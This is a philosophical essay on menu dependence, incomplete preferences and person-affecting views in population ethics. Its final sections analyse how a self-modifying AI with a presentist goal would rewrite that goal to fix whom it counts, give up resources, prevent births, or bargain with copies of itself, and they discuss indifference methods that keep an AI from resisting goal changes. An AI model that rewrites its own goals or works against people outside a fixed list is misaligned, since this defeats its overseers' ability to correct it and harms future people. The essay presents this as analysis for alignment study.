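- **Aizerman's Axiom:** if a smaller menu still contains every permissible option from the larger one, then whatever is permissible in the smaller menu was already permissible in the larger one. In symbols, if C(*T*) ⊆ *S* ⊆ *T*, then C(*S*) ⊆ C(*T*).

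In other words, taking options away never makes a permissible option wrong, and taking wrong options away never makes another wrong option permissible.

Stewart illustrates Path Independence with a couple in their forties, in a case based on one of Parfit's. If they can only have a child with a mild disability, they may have that child or no child. If they could also have the same child without the disability, they may have the child without it or no child, but not the child with it. Whether they may have the child with the disability therefore depends on whether a third option is available, and Path Independence allows this. Suppose they first compare the two ways of having the child and rule out having it with the disability. They may then choose either remaining option, just as they may when they consider all three at once.

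Harm minimizers and actualists give the same pattern of verdicts about Alice. As a result, their menu dependence in that case is fairly mild. Stewart explains that a path-independent agent behaves as if it had several complete, transitive rankings and could choose anything that comes top on at least one. The couple's verdicts fit two rankings:

- the child without the disability, then the child with it, then no child;
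- no child, then the child without the disability, then the child with it.

Having the child with the disability ranks first on neither, so it is permissible only when the couple cannot have the same child without the disability.

Necessitarians violate Property α even in Alice's case, since removing "no one" makes the slightly happy life impermissible.

Expanded Non-Identity is harder. Suppose a narrow view gives the natural verdict on each pair of options: it permits either creating Amy alone or creating Bobby alone, requires creating both rather than Amy alone, and requires creating Bobby alone rather than both. If it permits creating Amy alone when all three options are available, it violates Property α, because creating Amy alone is wrong when the only other option is creating both. If it permits creating both, it also violates Property α, because creating both is wrong when the only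 other option is creating Bobby alone. If it permits only creating Bobby alone, it violates Aizerman's Axiom, because removing the wrong option of creating both makes creating Amy alone permissible. No answer satisfies Path Independence.

If an agent adopts the last solution, its choice can depend on the order in which it compares the options. If it considers all three together, it must create Bobby alone. If it first compares creating Bobby alone with creating both people, it rules out creating both, and may then create either Amy alone or Bobby alone.

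### The mere addition paradox under weaker assumptions

A similar problem arises with larger populations. Stewart's main result concerns the mere addition paradox, Parfit's original version of the puzzle behind the A, A+, Z cycle. The result doesn't assume that the agent has a ranking. The following numbers fit the proof.

| World | Original 1 million people | Other 99 million people | Total welfare |
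|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | They do not exist | 100 million |
| A+ | 100 | 1 | 199 million |
| E | 2 | 2 | 200 million |

Stewart makes two assumptions about value. Mere Addition is the claim that when everyone's life is worth living, adding people is permissible if the only alternative is not adding them. It therefore permits A+ when the only other option is A. Non-Anti-Egalitarianism is the claim that an unequal population is impermissible if the only alternative is a perfectly equal population of the same size with more total welfare. It therefore rules out A+ when the only other option is E.

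Now suppose all three worlds are available. A+ is impermissible, because otherwise Property α would make it permissible in a choice between A+ and E, and it isn't. Nor can A be the only permissible world. If it were, then by Aizerman's Axiom removing E could not make A+ permissible, but A+ is permissible when only A and A+ are available. So E must be permissible among the three, and by Property α it must also be permissible in a choice between A and E. This is a weak form of the Repugnant Conclusion, because it makes E permissible without requiring it.

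Harm minimizers avoid this conclusion by violating Aizerman's Axiom. When all three worlds are available, choosing A does no harm, choosing A+ does 99 million units of harm and choosing E does 98 million, so harm minimizers must choose A. If E is not available, choosing A+ does no harm and they may choose either A or A+. Stewart finds the same pattern in Johann Frick's argument that A+ is unjust when E is available, because the agent could have given the newcomers an equal share.

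A fixed-date presentist whose date falls before the 99 million exist avoids the conclusion differently, by rejecting Non-Anti-Egalitarianism. It ranks the worlds by the welfare of the original million and so chooses A+ over E. The agent satisfies Path Independence because it uses a single ranking, but that ranking ignores the newcomers.

Stewart also considers replacing Aizerman's Axiom with a weaker condition that Frick's choices satisfy. The agent would then behave as if it had several rankings that contain no strict cycles but need not be transitive. This condition would also let a losing option stop another from winning. One such ranking puts Bobby alone above Amy and Bobby together, and the two together above Amy alone, but doesn't put Bobby alone above Amy alone. This kind of menu dependence therefore still involves the failure of transitivity that caused the original problem.

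### An agent that controls its own menu

For an agent with a fixed utility function, removing an option can never raise the highest utility it can reach. It may give something up to remove an option if it expects to be tempted by it later, or if other people would react to it, but not simply because the option is available. An agent whose permissions depend on which options are available can have a reason to give something up even without such effects.

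Suppose an agent has a narrow view on which Bobby alone is the only permissible choice in Expanded Non-Identity, and it picks the cheapest permissible option. Creating Amy alone costs $10,000, creating Bobby alone costs $50,000, and creating both costs $20,000. With all three options available, the agent must spend $50,000 on Bobby. If it could no longer create both, it could create Amy alone for $10,000. So it would pay up to $40,000 to remove the option of creating both, which it was never going to choose. If removal costs $30,000, the agent spends $40,000 in total to create Amy at 1, when it could have created both Amy at 10 and Bobby for $20,000.

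Necessitarians have the opposite incentive. Suppose an agent has to create Alice, and can make her either slightly happy for $10,000 or very happy for $50,000. Necessitarianism requires it to make her very happy, because she will exist either way. If the agent could also cancel her creation, her existence would be optional and it would be permitted to make her only slightly happy. It would therefore pay up to $40,000 for a right to cancel that it doesn't intend to use. The incentives differ because the views violate different conditions. Violating Aizerman's Axiom gives an agent reason to get rid of wrong options, whereas violating Property α can give it reason to acquire options it will never use.

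Thornley makes a similar point about the waiter in the Morgenbesser story, who could make more dishes permissible by taking ones that are wrong to choose off the menu. One defence is that the waiter only tells Morgenbesser what is available, and it isn't strange for information to change what someone ought to do. That is a good answer for an agent that discovers what its options are, but it doesn't help if the agent can change those options itself.

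A better defence is that the agent should judge whole plans. When it considers paying for the removal, it can still create both people. Paying and then creating Amy would leave her 9 units below what she could have had, so harm minimization forbids the plan. Frick similarly says that, in money pumps, an agent that knows it will receive several offers in sequence should judge them as though all were available at once.

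This works if the agent foresees the removal and counts the lost option against itself. If it considers only the options available now, it can remove the option today and create Amy tomorrow without breaking its rule at either step. To prevent this, the rule must count options that no longer exist, so its verdicts depend on the past.

### Writing the menu into the outcome

Someone could object that "Amy at 1" is two different outcomes. In one, Amy could not have had a better life. In the other, she could have had a life at 10, but the agent chose not to give it to her. If so, an agent that treats them differently isn't inconsistent.

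Sen's examples suggest this reply. Besides the guest who won't take the largest slice of cake, Sen describes someone who would go to an acquaintance's house for tea, but stays away when the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, explain that the cake eater follows a rule of politeness whose requirements depend on which slices are on the plate, while the tea drinker learns something about the acquaintance from the offer. Amy's case is more like the cake case, because the extra option reveals nothing new about what her life at 1 would be like.

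Both of Sen's examples violate Property α, and redescribing the options removes the violation. "Tea when only tea is on offer" and "tea when cocaine is also on offer" become separate options, so the smaller menu is no longer part of the larger one and Property α doesn't apply. Baccelli and Mongin develop this redescription with the formal tools of choice theory and conclude that it still saves the condition only trivially, because the new descriptions leave nothing for it to rule out.

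Some philosophers have tried to limit redescription. Broome proposes that we treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. This would stop an agent from distinguishing outcomes by the colour of a lever. It doesn't settle Amy's case, because harm minimizers think it is rational to care whether she could have had a better life, and their opponents disagree. We would have to resolve that dispute before we could apply Broome's principle.

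If verdicts can depend without limit on the options available or on past choices, any behaviour counts as consistent. Stewart shows this for choices from menus. For any pattern of choices, we can rank the options the agent chooses from each menu above the ones it doesn't. Each of these rankings is transitive, and together they reproduce all the choices.

The same trick works for behaviour over time. Let *h* be a complete history, which includes every situation the agent faces and everything it does. Take any rule that specifies an action for each situation, and define

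*u*(*h*) = 1 if the agent follows the rule throughout *h*, and 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows the rule has expected utility 1, the highest possible, so it satisfies every axiom of expected-utility theory. The rule could be to accept all three of Shah's trades and finish 98 cents poorer. By this utility function, the agent has lost nothing, since it wanted a history in which it made those trades. If a utility function can depend on anything in the history, any behaviour is coherent, so coherence cannot rule out a person-affecting view or require the total view.

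Any real constraint has to come from limits on what the utility function can depend on. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, discussing alternatives to expected-utility theory, prefers to keep the simple rule of maximizing expected utility and put the constraints on the utility function. For population ethics, one natural limit is to let utility depend only on who exists and how well their lives go. The agent then cannot distinguish Amy having welfare 1 from Amy having welfare 1 when she could have had 10, and the objections to menu dependence return.

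Even if we allow the distinction, the agent may still want to change the options available to it. Suppose it minimizes the sum of its spending and the harm it does, counting each unit of harm as $10,000. The table shows this total for each plan when the agent can pay $30,000 to remove the option of creating both.

| Plan | Harm counted from the options left at creation | Harm counted from the options available at the start |
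|---|---|---|
| Create Amy alone | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Create Bobby alone | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Create both | $920,000 | $920,000 |
| Remove the option, then create Amy alone | $40,000 | $130,000 |

If harm depends on the options left at the moment of creation, paying for the removal is the cheapest plan, but if it depends on the options available at the start, the agent creates Bobby alone. Both agents are coherent because each has a fixed utility function over histories, so the designers would have to choose between them on moral grounds. The second rule must also specify when the start was.

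### Outcomes that nobody chooses

The philosopher Andreas Mogensen objects to using menu dependence to defend claims about which outcomes are better. An outcome might come about without being an option for anyone, and then there is no menu for its value to depend on.

Mogensen also gives an argument against neutrality that makes the objection easier to see. In the table below, the last person's welfare in D is 7 instead of Mogensen's 6. The argument works only if D has a higher total than C, and with 6 the totals would be equal.

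| Outcome | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | −2 | – | – |
| B | 5 | – | 2 | 2 |
| C | 5 | 2 | 2 | – |
| D | 5 | −2 | 7 | – |

B seems better than A, since it has two people with good lives in place of someone whose life is not worth living. B and C seem equally good, because they have the same number of people at the same levels of welfare. D is better than C, at least on a utilitarian view of fixed populations, because it has the same people and more total welfare. So D is better than A. But D differs from A only in having an extra person with a good life, and according to neutrality that cannot make D better. Someone who keeps neutrality and accepts the other comparisons has to deny that B is better than A, which Mogensen finds absurd.

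A defender of menu dependence could say that B is better than A only when C and D are not available. Mogensen asks us to imagine that the four outcomes are ways the world might turn out and that nobody can choose any of them. There is then no set of options for the ranking to depend on. If an extra happy person makes the world better when she comes into existence without anyone's choice, it is hard to see why she wouldn't when someone creates her on purpose.

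A defender could also resist the argument by taking a narrow view and denying that B and C are equally good, since they contain different people. Or the defender could give up ranking outcomes and say only which actions are permissible. Mogensen finds theories of this kind much more plausible, though he still thinks it very hard to defend the claim that extra happy lives don't make an outcome better.

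An expected-utility maximizer can't make that retreat so easily, because its options are usually lotteries. Suppose one policy gives a 50% chance that Alice exists and is slightly happy, and a 50% chance that she never exists. The agent needs a utility for each result, even though it can't control which one occurs. A rule about which actions are permissible doesn't supply those utilities, so the agent would need a separate account of how the two results compare, or it would have to leave them unranked.

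## Neutrality about new people as a gap in the ranking

An agent could also leave the world with Alice and the world without her unranked, so that neither is better and they are not equally good. Rabinowicz calls such worlds incommensurate and thinks this is the right way to understand neutrality about new people. It avoids the contradiction of treating neutrality as a tie, because a world where Alice is very happy can be better than one where she is slightly happy, even though neither is ranked against the world without her.

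If the two worlds were tied, adding a cent to one would make the agent prefer it. With a gap in the ranking, the extra cent need not settle the choice. The agent's preferences remain transitive but are no longer complete.

Broome suspected that the gap was an ad hoc device. The usual examples of incommensurable options involve a conflict between two kinds of value, as when Sartre's student has to choose between his country and his family, but a world with one more person seems only to contain more of the same value. Rabinowicz replies with an analysis of "better" on which one world is better than another if and only if we are required to prefer it. Some people might want to add anyone whose life is slightly good, while others might set a higher threshold. If both preferences are permissible, neither world is better, which explains the gap without a conflict of values. In *On Parity and the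 Intuition of Neutrality*, Qizilbash defends this kind of account and another on which the two worlds are roughly equal.

### A range of critical levels

The idea has a precise form, which Thornley (2023), in *Papers in Population Ethics*, calls a critical-range view. For any critical level *q*, the value of a world *X* is

*v*(*X*, *q*) = Σ (welfare − *q*), summed over everyone who exists in *X*.

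A critical-range view compares worlds at every critical level *q* in some range. One world is better than another if and only if it has the higher value at every level in the range. If each world has the higher value at some level, they are unranked. At level *q*, the difference in value between two worlds is the difference in total welfare minus *q* times the difference in the number of people, so checking the two ends of the range is enough.

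With a range from 0 to 10, Huemer's three worlds no longer form a cycle.

| World | Value at level 0 | Value at level 10 |
|---|---|---|
| A (1 million people at 100) | 100 million | 90 million |
| A+ (1 million at 101, 99 million at 1) | 200 million | −800 million |
| Z (100 million at 3) | 300 million | −700 million |

Z is better than A+, and A is unranked against both.

This range is too narrow for anyone who is neutral about adding a very happy Alice, because adding her at welfare 100 is worth at least 90 at every level in the range. An agent that is neutral about all good lives needs a range with no upper limit. With such a range, adding people never makes a world better, and a larger population is worse than a smaller one only if its total welfare is lower.

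When two worlds have the same number of people, *q* cancels out and the one with more total welfare is better. Creating Bobby with welfare 100 is therefore better than creating Amy with welfare 1, although it is better for nobody. A critical-range view can keep neutrality, but it gives up the person-affecting restriction in cases like this one.

### Greedy neutrality

If an existing person loses 5 units of welfare and a new person is created with a welfare of 8, the change in value is −5 + (8 − *q*), where the level *q* ranges from 0 to 10. The change therefore runs from +3 at level 0 to −7 at level 10. The loss alone would make the world worse, but with the new person added, the result is unranked against the original. Similarly, a gain of 5 for the existing person would alone make the world better, but if a new person is also created with a welfare of 1, the change runs from +6 to −4, so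 the world is no better.

Broome calls this greedy neutrality and considers it his most serious objection. He argues that a bad thing combined with a neutral thing should be bad overall, yet here the combination is neutral.

The problem doesn't depend on the formula. Rabinowicz sets out Broome's argument with four worlds, which also contain a third person, Adam, whose welfare is the same in all four.

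| World | Eve | Cain |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | does not exist |
| B | 4 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 |
| D | 3 | does not exist |

Suppose that adding Cain is neutral at welfare levels 1 and 3. B is A with Cain added at 1, and C is D with Cain added at 3. Eve is worse off in C and D than in A. C is better than B, since it has the same people, more total welfare and more equality. If A were at least as good as C, it would be better than B, which contradicts the neutrality of adding Cain at 1. If C were better than A, it would also be better than D, since D is worse than A for Eve, and this contradicts the neutrality of adding Cain at 3. A and C must therefore be unranked, although Eve is worse off in C. Anyone who accepts two neutral levels, transitivity and the ranking of C over B has to accept some greed.

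Larger numbers of new people can offset larger harms. Twelve new people at 8 are enough to offset a loss of 90 units to an existing person, because they add 96 units if the critical level is 0. Broome's example is global warming, which will kill many people but also lead to the existence of many who would not otherwise have lived. He finds it incredible that its overall effect might not be bad. Rabinowicz points out that Broome's own theory has a similar result, because Broome believes in a single critical level whose location is vague, so it can be indeterminate whether such an event is bad.

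Thornley sharpens the objection with blank lives, which contain nothing good and nothing bad. At level 10, a million people at welfare 100 are ahead of a million at −100 by 200 million. If a blank life has welfare 0, each one added to the happy population reduces that lead by 10, so after 20 million blank lives the happy population is no longer better than the miserable one. Thornley proves that moving the range doesn't avoid the problem, because some other nearly blank lives then have the same effect.

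Rabinowicz replies that the objection confuses two meanings of "neutral". A change can be neutral because it leaves the value of the world exactly the same, so we can ignore it when something else changes too. Or it can be neutral because, by itself, it makes the world neither better nor worse. The gap view claims only the second, and there is no reason to expect such a change to leave other gains and losses untouched. This reply defends the view's consistency well, but it is less helpful to someone who wanted neutrality to protect existing people, since that requires the first meaning. The view still rules out pointless harm, because if the agent could have created the new person at 8 without taking 5 units from anyone, taking them is worse at every level.

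### Trading across the gap

An agent with incomplete preferences can also be money-pumped. It holds A, swaps it for B, and then swaps B for a slightly worse version of A. If B is unranked against both versions of A, neither swap goes against the agent's preferences.

For example, A could be a future with no new person and B the same future with a new person at 8. The agent first plans to create her, then cancels the plan, which takes one unit from an existing person. If the range is 0 to 10, the second swap changes the value by −1 − (8 − *q*), which runs from −9 to +1. Each swap is therefore permissible, but the agent ends up back at A with one unit less for the existing person.

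Gustafsson doesn't think this money pump is enough to refute incomplete preferences, because the agent doesn't have to accept the second swap. It might stop at B, and then the exploiter has only traded one thing for another. The agent can also protect itself by refusing the first swap, since accepting it could lead to something worse than A but not to anything better.

However, this caution makes a second pump possible. Suppose that an existing person has welfare 50 and the agent knows that it will receive these offers in order:

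1. It can take half a unit from the existing person, create no one and receive no more offers.
2. If it refuses, it can take one unit from the existing person, create no one and receive no more offers.
3. If it refuses again, it can create the new person at 8 at no cost.
4. If it refuses all three, it must either create no one at no cost, or create the new person and take half a unit from the existing one.

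The last two options are unranked, so the agent might choose either. Refusing the third offer could therefore lead it to create the new person with a loss to the existing person, which is worse than creating her without one, and couldn't lead to anything better. A cautious agent would accept the third offer. At the second offer, it would then choose between taking one unit and creating the new person without a loss. These are also unranked, so it might take the unit. Refusing the first offer could thus lead to a worse outcome but not a better one, so the agent accepts it and takes half a unit from the existing person, even though it could have created no one and taken nothing.

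### Never choosing worse than what was passed up

The agent could instead follow a rule never to choose an option worse than one it passed up earlier. In the simpler pump, this rule would stop it from paying to cancel the new person, because it could have kept the original future for free.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) formalizes this idea as a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each point, the agent identifies which of the available plans are still acceptable, then follows any of these that was not worse than another of them at an earlier point. In the four-offer case, every plan that takes something from the existing person is worse than a plan that leads to the same population without that loss. The only plans left are to create no one and to create the new person, in both cases taking nothing from the existing person, so the agent refuses the first two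 offers.

Petersen was responding to Wentworth and Lorell (2023), who argued in *Why Not Subagents?* that an agent with incomplete preferences will follow a plan that is worse than another by its own preferences. He proves that agents who use the rule never accept a sure loss or forgo a sure gain. Their preferences don't have to be transitive, as long as they contain no cycle of "at least as good as" that includes a strict preference. The result extends to choices under uncertainty. If the agent picks the plan that now looks acceptable, the proof requires that the probability of an event not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. This condition is unnecessary if the agent uses backward induction.

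Gustafsson's case for caution depends on rejecting rules of this kind. Once the agent has swapped A for B, A is no longer available, so he thinks only the agent's preferences among the remaining options should guide its next choice. He also argues that a sequence of choices can be irrational only if at least one choice in it is, because nobody chooses a whole sequence at one moment. So if the two-swap sequence is irrational, the mistake must be the first swap.

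Petersen's rule has an advantage over resolute choice, which can require an agent to carry out a plan against its present preferences. The rule only selects among options that the agent's preferences leave open, so the agent loses nothing by its own standards in following it. Gustafsson's argument may show that breaking the rule at the second swap wouldn't be irrational, but it doesn't show that an agent is unable to follow the rule or that one following it could be money-pumped.

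But the rule makes choices depend on history. Suppose two agents with the same preferences can each keep a planned person at welfare 8 or cancel her, which would leave someone else one unit worse off. An agent that earlier passed up a future without her in which no one bore that loss must keep her, while one that never had this option may do either. If an agent loses its record of what it passed up, the rule no longer protects it.

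Thornley's two-lever case shows how much this can matter. If the neutral range is wide, say 0 to 200, creating Amy at 1 and creating Bobby at 100 are both neutral. Suppose the agent has created Amy. If it doesn't also create Bobby, the outcome is Amy alone, which is worse than Bobby alone, an option it could have had. The rule therefore requires it to create Bobby, though it could have declined to create him if it had never created Amy. The restrictive wide view implies the same thing, so Thornley's objection to letting past choices matter applies here too.

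### Gambles

Incomplete preferences also cause trouble under uncertainty. Suppose that a planned person will have welfare 6, and the agent can leave the plan alone or toss a coin. On heads, it also creates a second person at 8. On tails, it cancels the first person. With a range from 0 to 10, neither result is better than leaving the plan alone. Yet the expected change in value from tossing the coin is

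½(8 − *q*) + ½(*q* − 6) = 1

at every level in the range, so an agent that compares expected values at each level prefers the gamble. It prefers a coin toss even though it doesn't prefer any result the toss can have.

*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (Lederman 2023) proposes an axiom that rules this out. If an agent prefers one lottery to another, it must prefer some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second. Complete preferences satisfy this axiom automatically. Lederman proves that if preferences are incomplete over a rich enough set of options, the axiom conflicts with independence, so the agent must give up one of the two.

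A related problem arises when an agent doesn't know which option is which. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two doors leads to a future with a new person and which leads to a future without her, and someone adds a cent behind the right-hand door. Both doors offer the same chance of each future, but the right-hand door makes each slightly better. However the coin landed, though, the future behind the right-hand door is not better than the one behind the left. Francis and Gustafsson argue in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* that an agent must prefer the right-hand door.

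### Filling the gap

An agent could avoid these difficulties by adopting a single critical level, which would complete its preferences. Gustafsson compares complete preferences to a calculator, which uses a method to work out each sum instead of storing every answer. A critical level provides such a method for comparing populations, and an agent that maximizes expected value at that level satisfies all the axioms.

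The agent can use any level in the range. At level 0, it has the total view and will take 5 units from an existing person to create someone at 8, because the net change is +3. At level 10, it refuses this trade because the net change is −7. Even if someone else could create the new person without taking anything from existing people, the agent would accept a loss of up to 2 units to existing people to prevent it. At level 3, it is indifferent to the original trade. Averaging several levels produces another level in the range.

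The same choice of level can appear in an agent's behaviour without deliberate revision. Wentworth and Lorell treat an agent with incomplete preferences as a group of subagents that can make contracts with one another. In a critical-range view, one subagent could have a critical level of 0 and another a critical level of 10. Suppose the agent will decide separately whether to create a person at welfare level 9 and whether to create a person at welfare level 1.

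| People created | Value at level 0 | Value at level 10 | Critical levels at which this is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | Above 9 |
| Only the person at 9 | 9 | −1 | Between 1 and 9 |
| Only the person at 1 | 1 | −9 | None |
| Both | 10 | −10 | Below 1 |

If the agent makes each decision arbitrarily, it might create only the person at 1. Both subagents would rather create only the person at 9, so they have reason to agree in advance to avoid that result. Petersen's rule also avoids it. Each of the three remaining patterns matches the choices of an agent with some fixed critical level. Wentworth and Lorell conclude more generally that an agent that avoids such losses will end up without serious gaps in its preferences, but they have not established what those preferences will be.

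Petersen disputes that the gaps have gone. He describes a mule that cannot compare hay with water and sets off towards one of them at random. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but this doesn't mean it prefers hay to water. A commenter on his post replied that, for practical purposes, what an agent does matters more than what it was originally permitted to do. An agent that picks a plan at the start and then acts as though its preferences were complete has completed them early.

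Unexpected options are harder for Petersen, because the agent cannot have planned for them. Suppose someone passes up a future without the new person that they could have had at no loss, and is later surprised by an offer to prevent her existence at some loss. They have to refuse, even though their preferences don't settle the choice. Petersen proves that choices remain arbitrary among options that are unranked against each other and not worse than any other option. He also proves a general limit on how far surprises can complete an agent's preferences, but this proof assumes that if X is comparable with Y, and Y with Z, then X is comparable with Z. Critical-range views violate this assumption, because a future in which an existing person suffers terribly can be worse than both the future with the new person and the future without her, although those two are unranked.

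If an agent completed its preferences through its choices, the resulting critical level could depend on which offers came first and how it happened to respond. On Rabinowicz's account, this need not be a mistake, since preferences based on any level in the range are permissible. But the agent would lose most of its neutrality, because with a single critical level it is neutral only about lives at exactly that level.

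The possible completions also have different drawbacks. At level 0, the agent accepts the Repugnant Conclusion. At level 10, each life at 8 counts as −2, so 5,501 people with good lives at 8 are worse than a hundred people in agony at −100. Thornley discusses this kind of result as the Sadistic Conclusion. The original view, with its range from 0 to 10, left those two populations unranked.

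## How an AI that counts only existing people would rewrite its goal

A presentist AI can rank all possible futures completely and transitively by adding up the welfare, in each future, of the people who exist now. But every birth changes whose welfare it counts, so the ranking changes over time. An AI that can modify itself can prevent these changes, and its present goal implies that it should.

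### Fixing the list

In *The Preference Utilitarian’s Time Inconsistency Problem*, Dai (2010) describes an AI whose goal is to satisfy the preferences of everyone who ever exists. Such an AI might replace us with people who are easier to please, or persuade us to be content with the world as it is. Dai therefore considers a goal that covers only "people who exist at the time of decision", so that creating contented people earns the AI nothing. If we use welfare instead of preferences, the AI's goal at time *t* is to maximize

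*U*ₜ(*w*) = Σ (welfare in future *w*), summed over the people who exist at *t*.

The AI can then reason as follows:

1. Today it judges futures by the welfare of the people who exist today.
2. After more people are born, it will judge by their welfare too, and will spend resources on them.
3. By today's goal, those resources would do more good if they went to today's people.
4. It can prevent the loss by replacing "people who exist at the time of decision" with "people who existed on" today's date.

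The AI would adopt fixed-date presentism as its new goal. This goal is reflectively stable because it ranks futures the same way at every later time, so the AI never has a reason to change it.

Suppose 10 people exist, 10 more will be born, and the AI will then share out 100 units of resources. Each person's welfare is the square root of the units they receive, so an equal split among the people who count gives them the most total welfare.

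| | Units for each of the first ten | Units for each newcomer | Total welfare of the first ten | Total welfare of the newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rewrite | 5 | 5 | 22.4 | 22.4 |
| Rewrite before the births | 10 | 0 | 31.6 | 0 |

Before the births, only the first ten people count, so the AI prefers 31.6 to 22.4 and rewrites its goal. It would give up as many as 50 of the 100 units to do so, since the other 50 would still give the first ten 5 units each. If it couldn't rewrite its goal, it could get the same result by handing out the resources early or by preventing the births.

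An AI that left its goal alone would evaluate the change differently after the births. It would then compare 44.7 for all twenty people with 31.6, and prefer not to have made the change.

The rewritten goal keeps the person-affecting restriction and makes it stricter, because newcomers who would have started to count at birth now never will. The AI has no comparable reason to adopt the total view. If it did, the first ten people's combined welfare would be at most 22.4, and it would be lower if the AI could create more people. When *n* people share 100 units equally, total welfare is 10√*n*, so a total utilitarian AI would keep adding people. With a hundred people, total welfare would be 100, but the first ten would have only 10 of that.

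Dai doubts that this is the right outcome and asks why the people alive at some arbitrary time should determine the whole future. The date does look arbitrary, because if the AI became able to modify itself only after the births, all twenty people would be on the list and each would get 5 units. The commenter wedrifid was happy with the fixed list and pointed out that many people alive now care about those who will come later.

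How much this helps the newcomers depends on whether the AI satisfies the first ten people's preferences or maximizes their welfare. If the first ten want each newcomer's welfare to count half as much as their own, an AI that satisfies preferences will give 8 units to each of the first ten and 2 to each newcomer. An AI that maximizes the welfare of the first ten will help the newcomers only if the newcomers' poverty makes the first ten worse off. Once everyone on the list has died, an AI that satisfies preferences may still carry out their wishes, but one that maximizes their welfare will be indifferent to what happens afterwards.

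Dai suggests considering Robin Hanson's approach instead, which counts past, future and merely possible people. This would also make the goal independent of the date, but it requires a way to weight these people. Another commenter noted that if every logically possible set of preferences gets equal weight, opposite preferences cancel out. A presentist AI would have no reason of its own to make this change, since it would give less weight to the people who count now.

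### Is there a single current goal?

In a comment under Dai's post, Mitchell Porter objected that an AI would have to be badly programmed to make the rewrite. A goal that changes with time and a goal fixed at today's value are different functions, so they assign different utilities to the same future. He argued that the phrase "current utility function" is ambiguous when utility depends on time.

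Dai's argument assumes that the AI judges the whole future by the list of people who exist at the moment it decides. But the AI could instead judge each moment of the future by the people who exist at that moment, and add up the results:

*V*(*w*) = Σ over all times *t* of (welfare at *t* of the people who exist at *t*).

This function doesn't change with the date, so the AI has no reason to rewrite it. But if people have welfare only while they exist, *V* is the total welfare of everyone who ever lives. In the example, the AI would share the resources equally among all twenty people, and it would also count the births as an improvement, because they raise total welfare from 31.6 to 44.7. Porter is right that a well-programmed AI could avoid the rewrite, but an AI that avoids it in this way has the total view from the start. Another commenter also pointed out that an AI that tries to maximize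 its output over all time ends up concerned with people who do not exist yet.

The problem can arise even when nobody is born, because existing people's preferences also change. The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed a rule that an AI should judge each decision by how well it satisfies people's current preferences, ignoring how it changes those preferences. For example, the AI would use a tribe's present preferences to decide whether to industrialize it. If it did, it would then follow the industrialized tribe's preferences. Justin Shovelain asked what would stop the AI from immediately changing itself to care only about the present preferences, since this would satisfy them very well. Armstrong conceded that the rule did not work as he had hoped.

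### When the births are certain

If the ten births are certain whatever the AI chooses, a necessitarian AI counts the newcomers before they are born. It plans to give everyone 5 units, sticks to this plan after the births, and gains nothing by rewriting its goal.

If the AI could prevent the births, the newcomers would not count until it lost that power. It would therefore have the same reason as a presentist AI to fix its list early. The more control an AI has over who will be born, the fewer future people count on this view.

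Even if the AI can't affect the number of births, it may affect who is born. A couple who conceive a moment earlier may have a different child, so an AI that influences people's daily lives could unintentionally change the identities of all ten newcomers. A narrow version of necessitarianism counts only the particular people who would exist whatever the AI chose, so it would then exclude all ten. A wide version could treat the children in one future as stand-ins for the children in another, so the newcomers would count.

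### Making the AI indifferent to births

Armstrong also developed indifference methods, which aim to let people change an AI's goal without giving the AI a reason to resist the change or cause it. When the goal changes, the AI's utility gets a correction equal to the utility it expected if the goal stayed the same, minus the utility it expects under the new goal. Someone could formalize a person-affecting view this way, treating each birth as the event that changes the goal.

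In the example, the first ten would have a total of 31.6 without the births. With the births and an equal split, all twenty would have a total of 44.7. The correction is therefore 31.6 − 44.7 = −13.1, and the AI's utility is 31.6 whether or not the births happen. If they happen and the AI gives everything to the first ten, its utility is 31.6 − 13.1 = 18.5. The AI is therefore neutral about the births, treats everyone equally afterwards, and has no reason to fix the list.

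This correction is right only for 100 units. If the AI unexpectedly had 200, its utility would be 44.7 without the births and 63.2 − 13.1 = 50.1 with them, so it would favor the births. To stay neutral, it has to recalculate the correction just before each birth.

But an AI that recalculates is neutral about too much. If it is going to create Alice, it doesn't care whether she will start out slightly happy or very happy, because the correction cancels whatever welfare it expects her to have. Yet making her very happy would be better for her and worse for nobody. The AI might accept a cent to furnish her room badly before she exists, then pay a dollar to refurnish it once her welfare counts.

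### Copies with different lists

A utility function built this way also depends on when and where someone builds it. A copy of the AI that starts a day later, or in a world with a slightly different history, will give priority to different people, so the copies will have conflicting goals even though they began with the same rule.

Suppose one copy fixed its list before the ten births and another fixed its list afterward. The early copy wants to give all 100 units to the first ten people, while the late copy wants to share them among all twenty. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning, and the fight destroys 20 units.

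| Result | Utility of the early copy | Utility of the late copy |
|---|---|---|
| Fight (expected) | 24.1 | 34.1 |
| Bargain: 8 units for each of the first ten, 2 for each newcomer | 28.3 | 42.4 |

Both copies do better with this bargain than with a fight. A single AI whose goal gave each newcomer's welfare half weight would choose the same division, so the copies could carry out the bargain by both adopting that goal. The goal would still give no weight to people born after the second list.

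A similar bargain between an AI and its future selves, in which the AI acts to benefit all the selves it expects to become and trusts them to do the same, works less well if the AI can rewrite its goal. Two copies that exist at the same time can threaten each other or trade, but a future self has no power yet, and the present AI can prevent that self from ever having the goal it would have bargained for. The AI therefore has no reason to offer its future selves anything unless it already cares about fairness between its selves.

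### Can an actualist AI settle on a choice?

Under actualism, people who will actually exist count before they are born, so a birth the AI already expects does not change its goal. If the AI is certain the ten births will happen, it counts all twenty people from the start and has no reason to fix the list at ten. But the AI's own choices can affect who will exist.

The earlier examples used what the philosopher Caspar Hare calls weak actualism, which judges each option by the people who would exist if the agent chose it. Strong actualism instead judges every option by the people who exist given what the agent actually does. Spencer applies strong actualism to several cases in *The Procreative Asymmetry and the Impossibility of Elusive Permission*. He assumes that a happy life is better for a person than never existing, and a miserable life worse, but that these comparisons hold only if the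 person actually exists.

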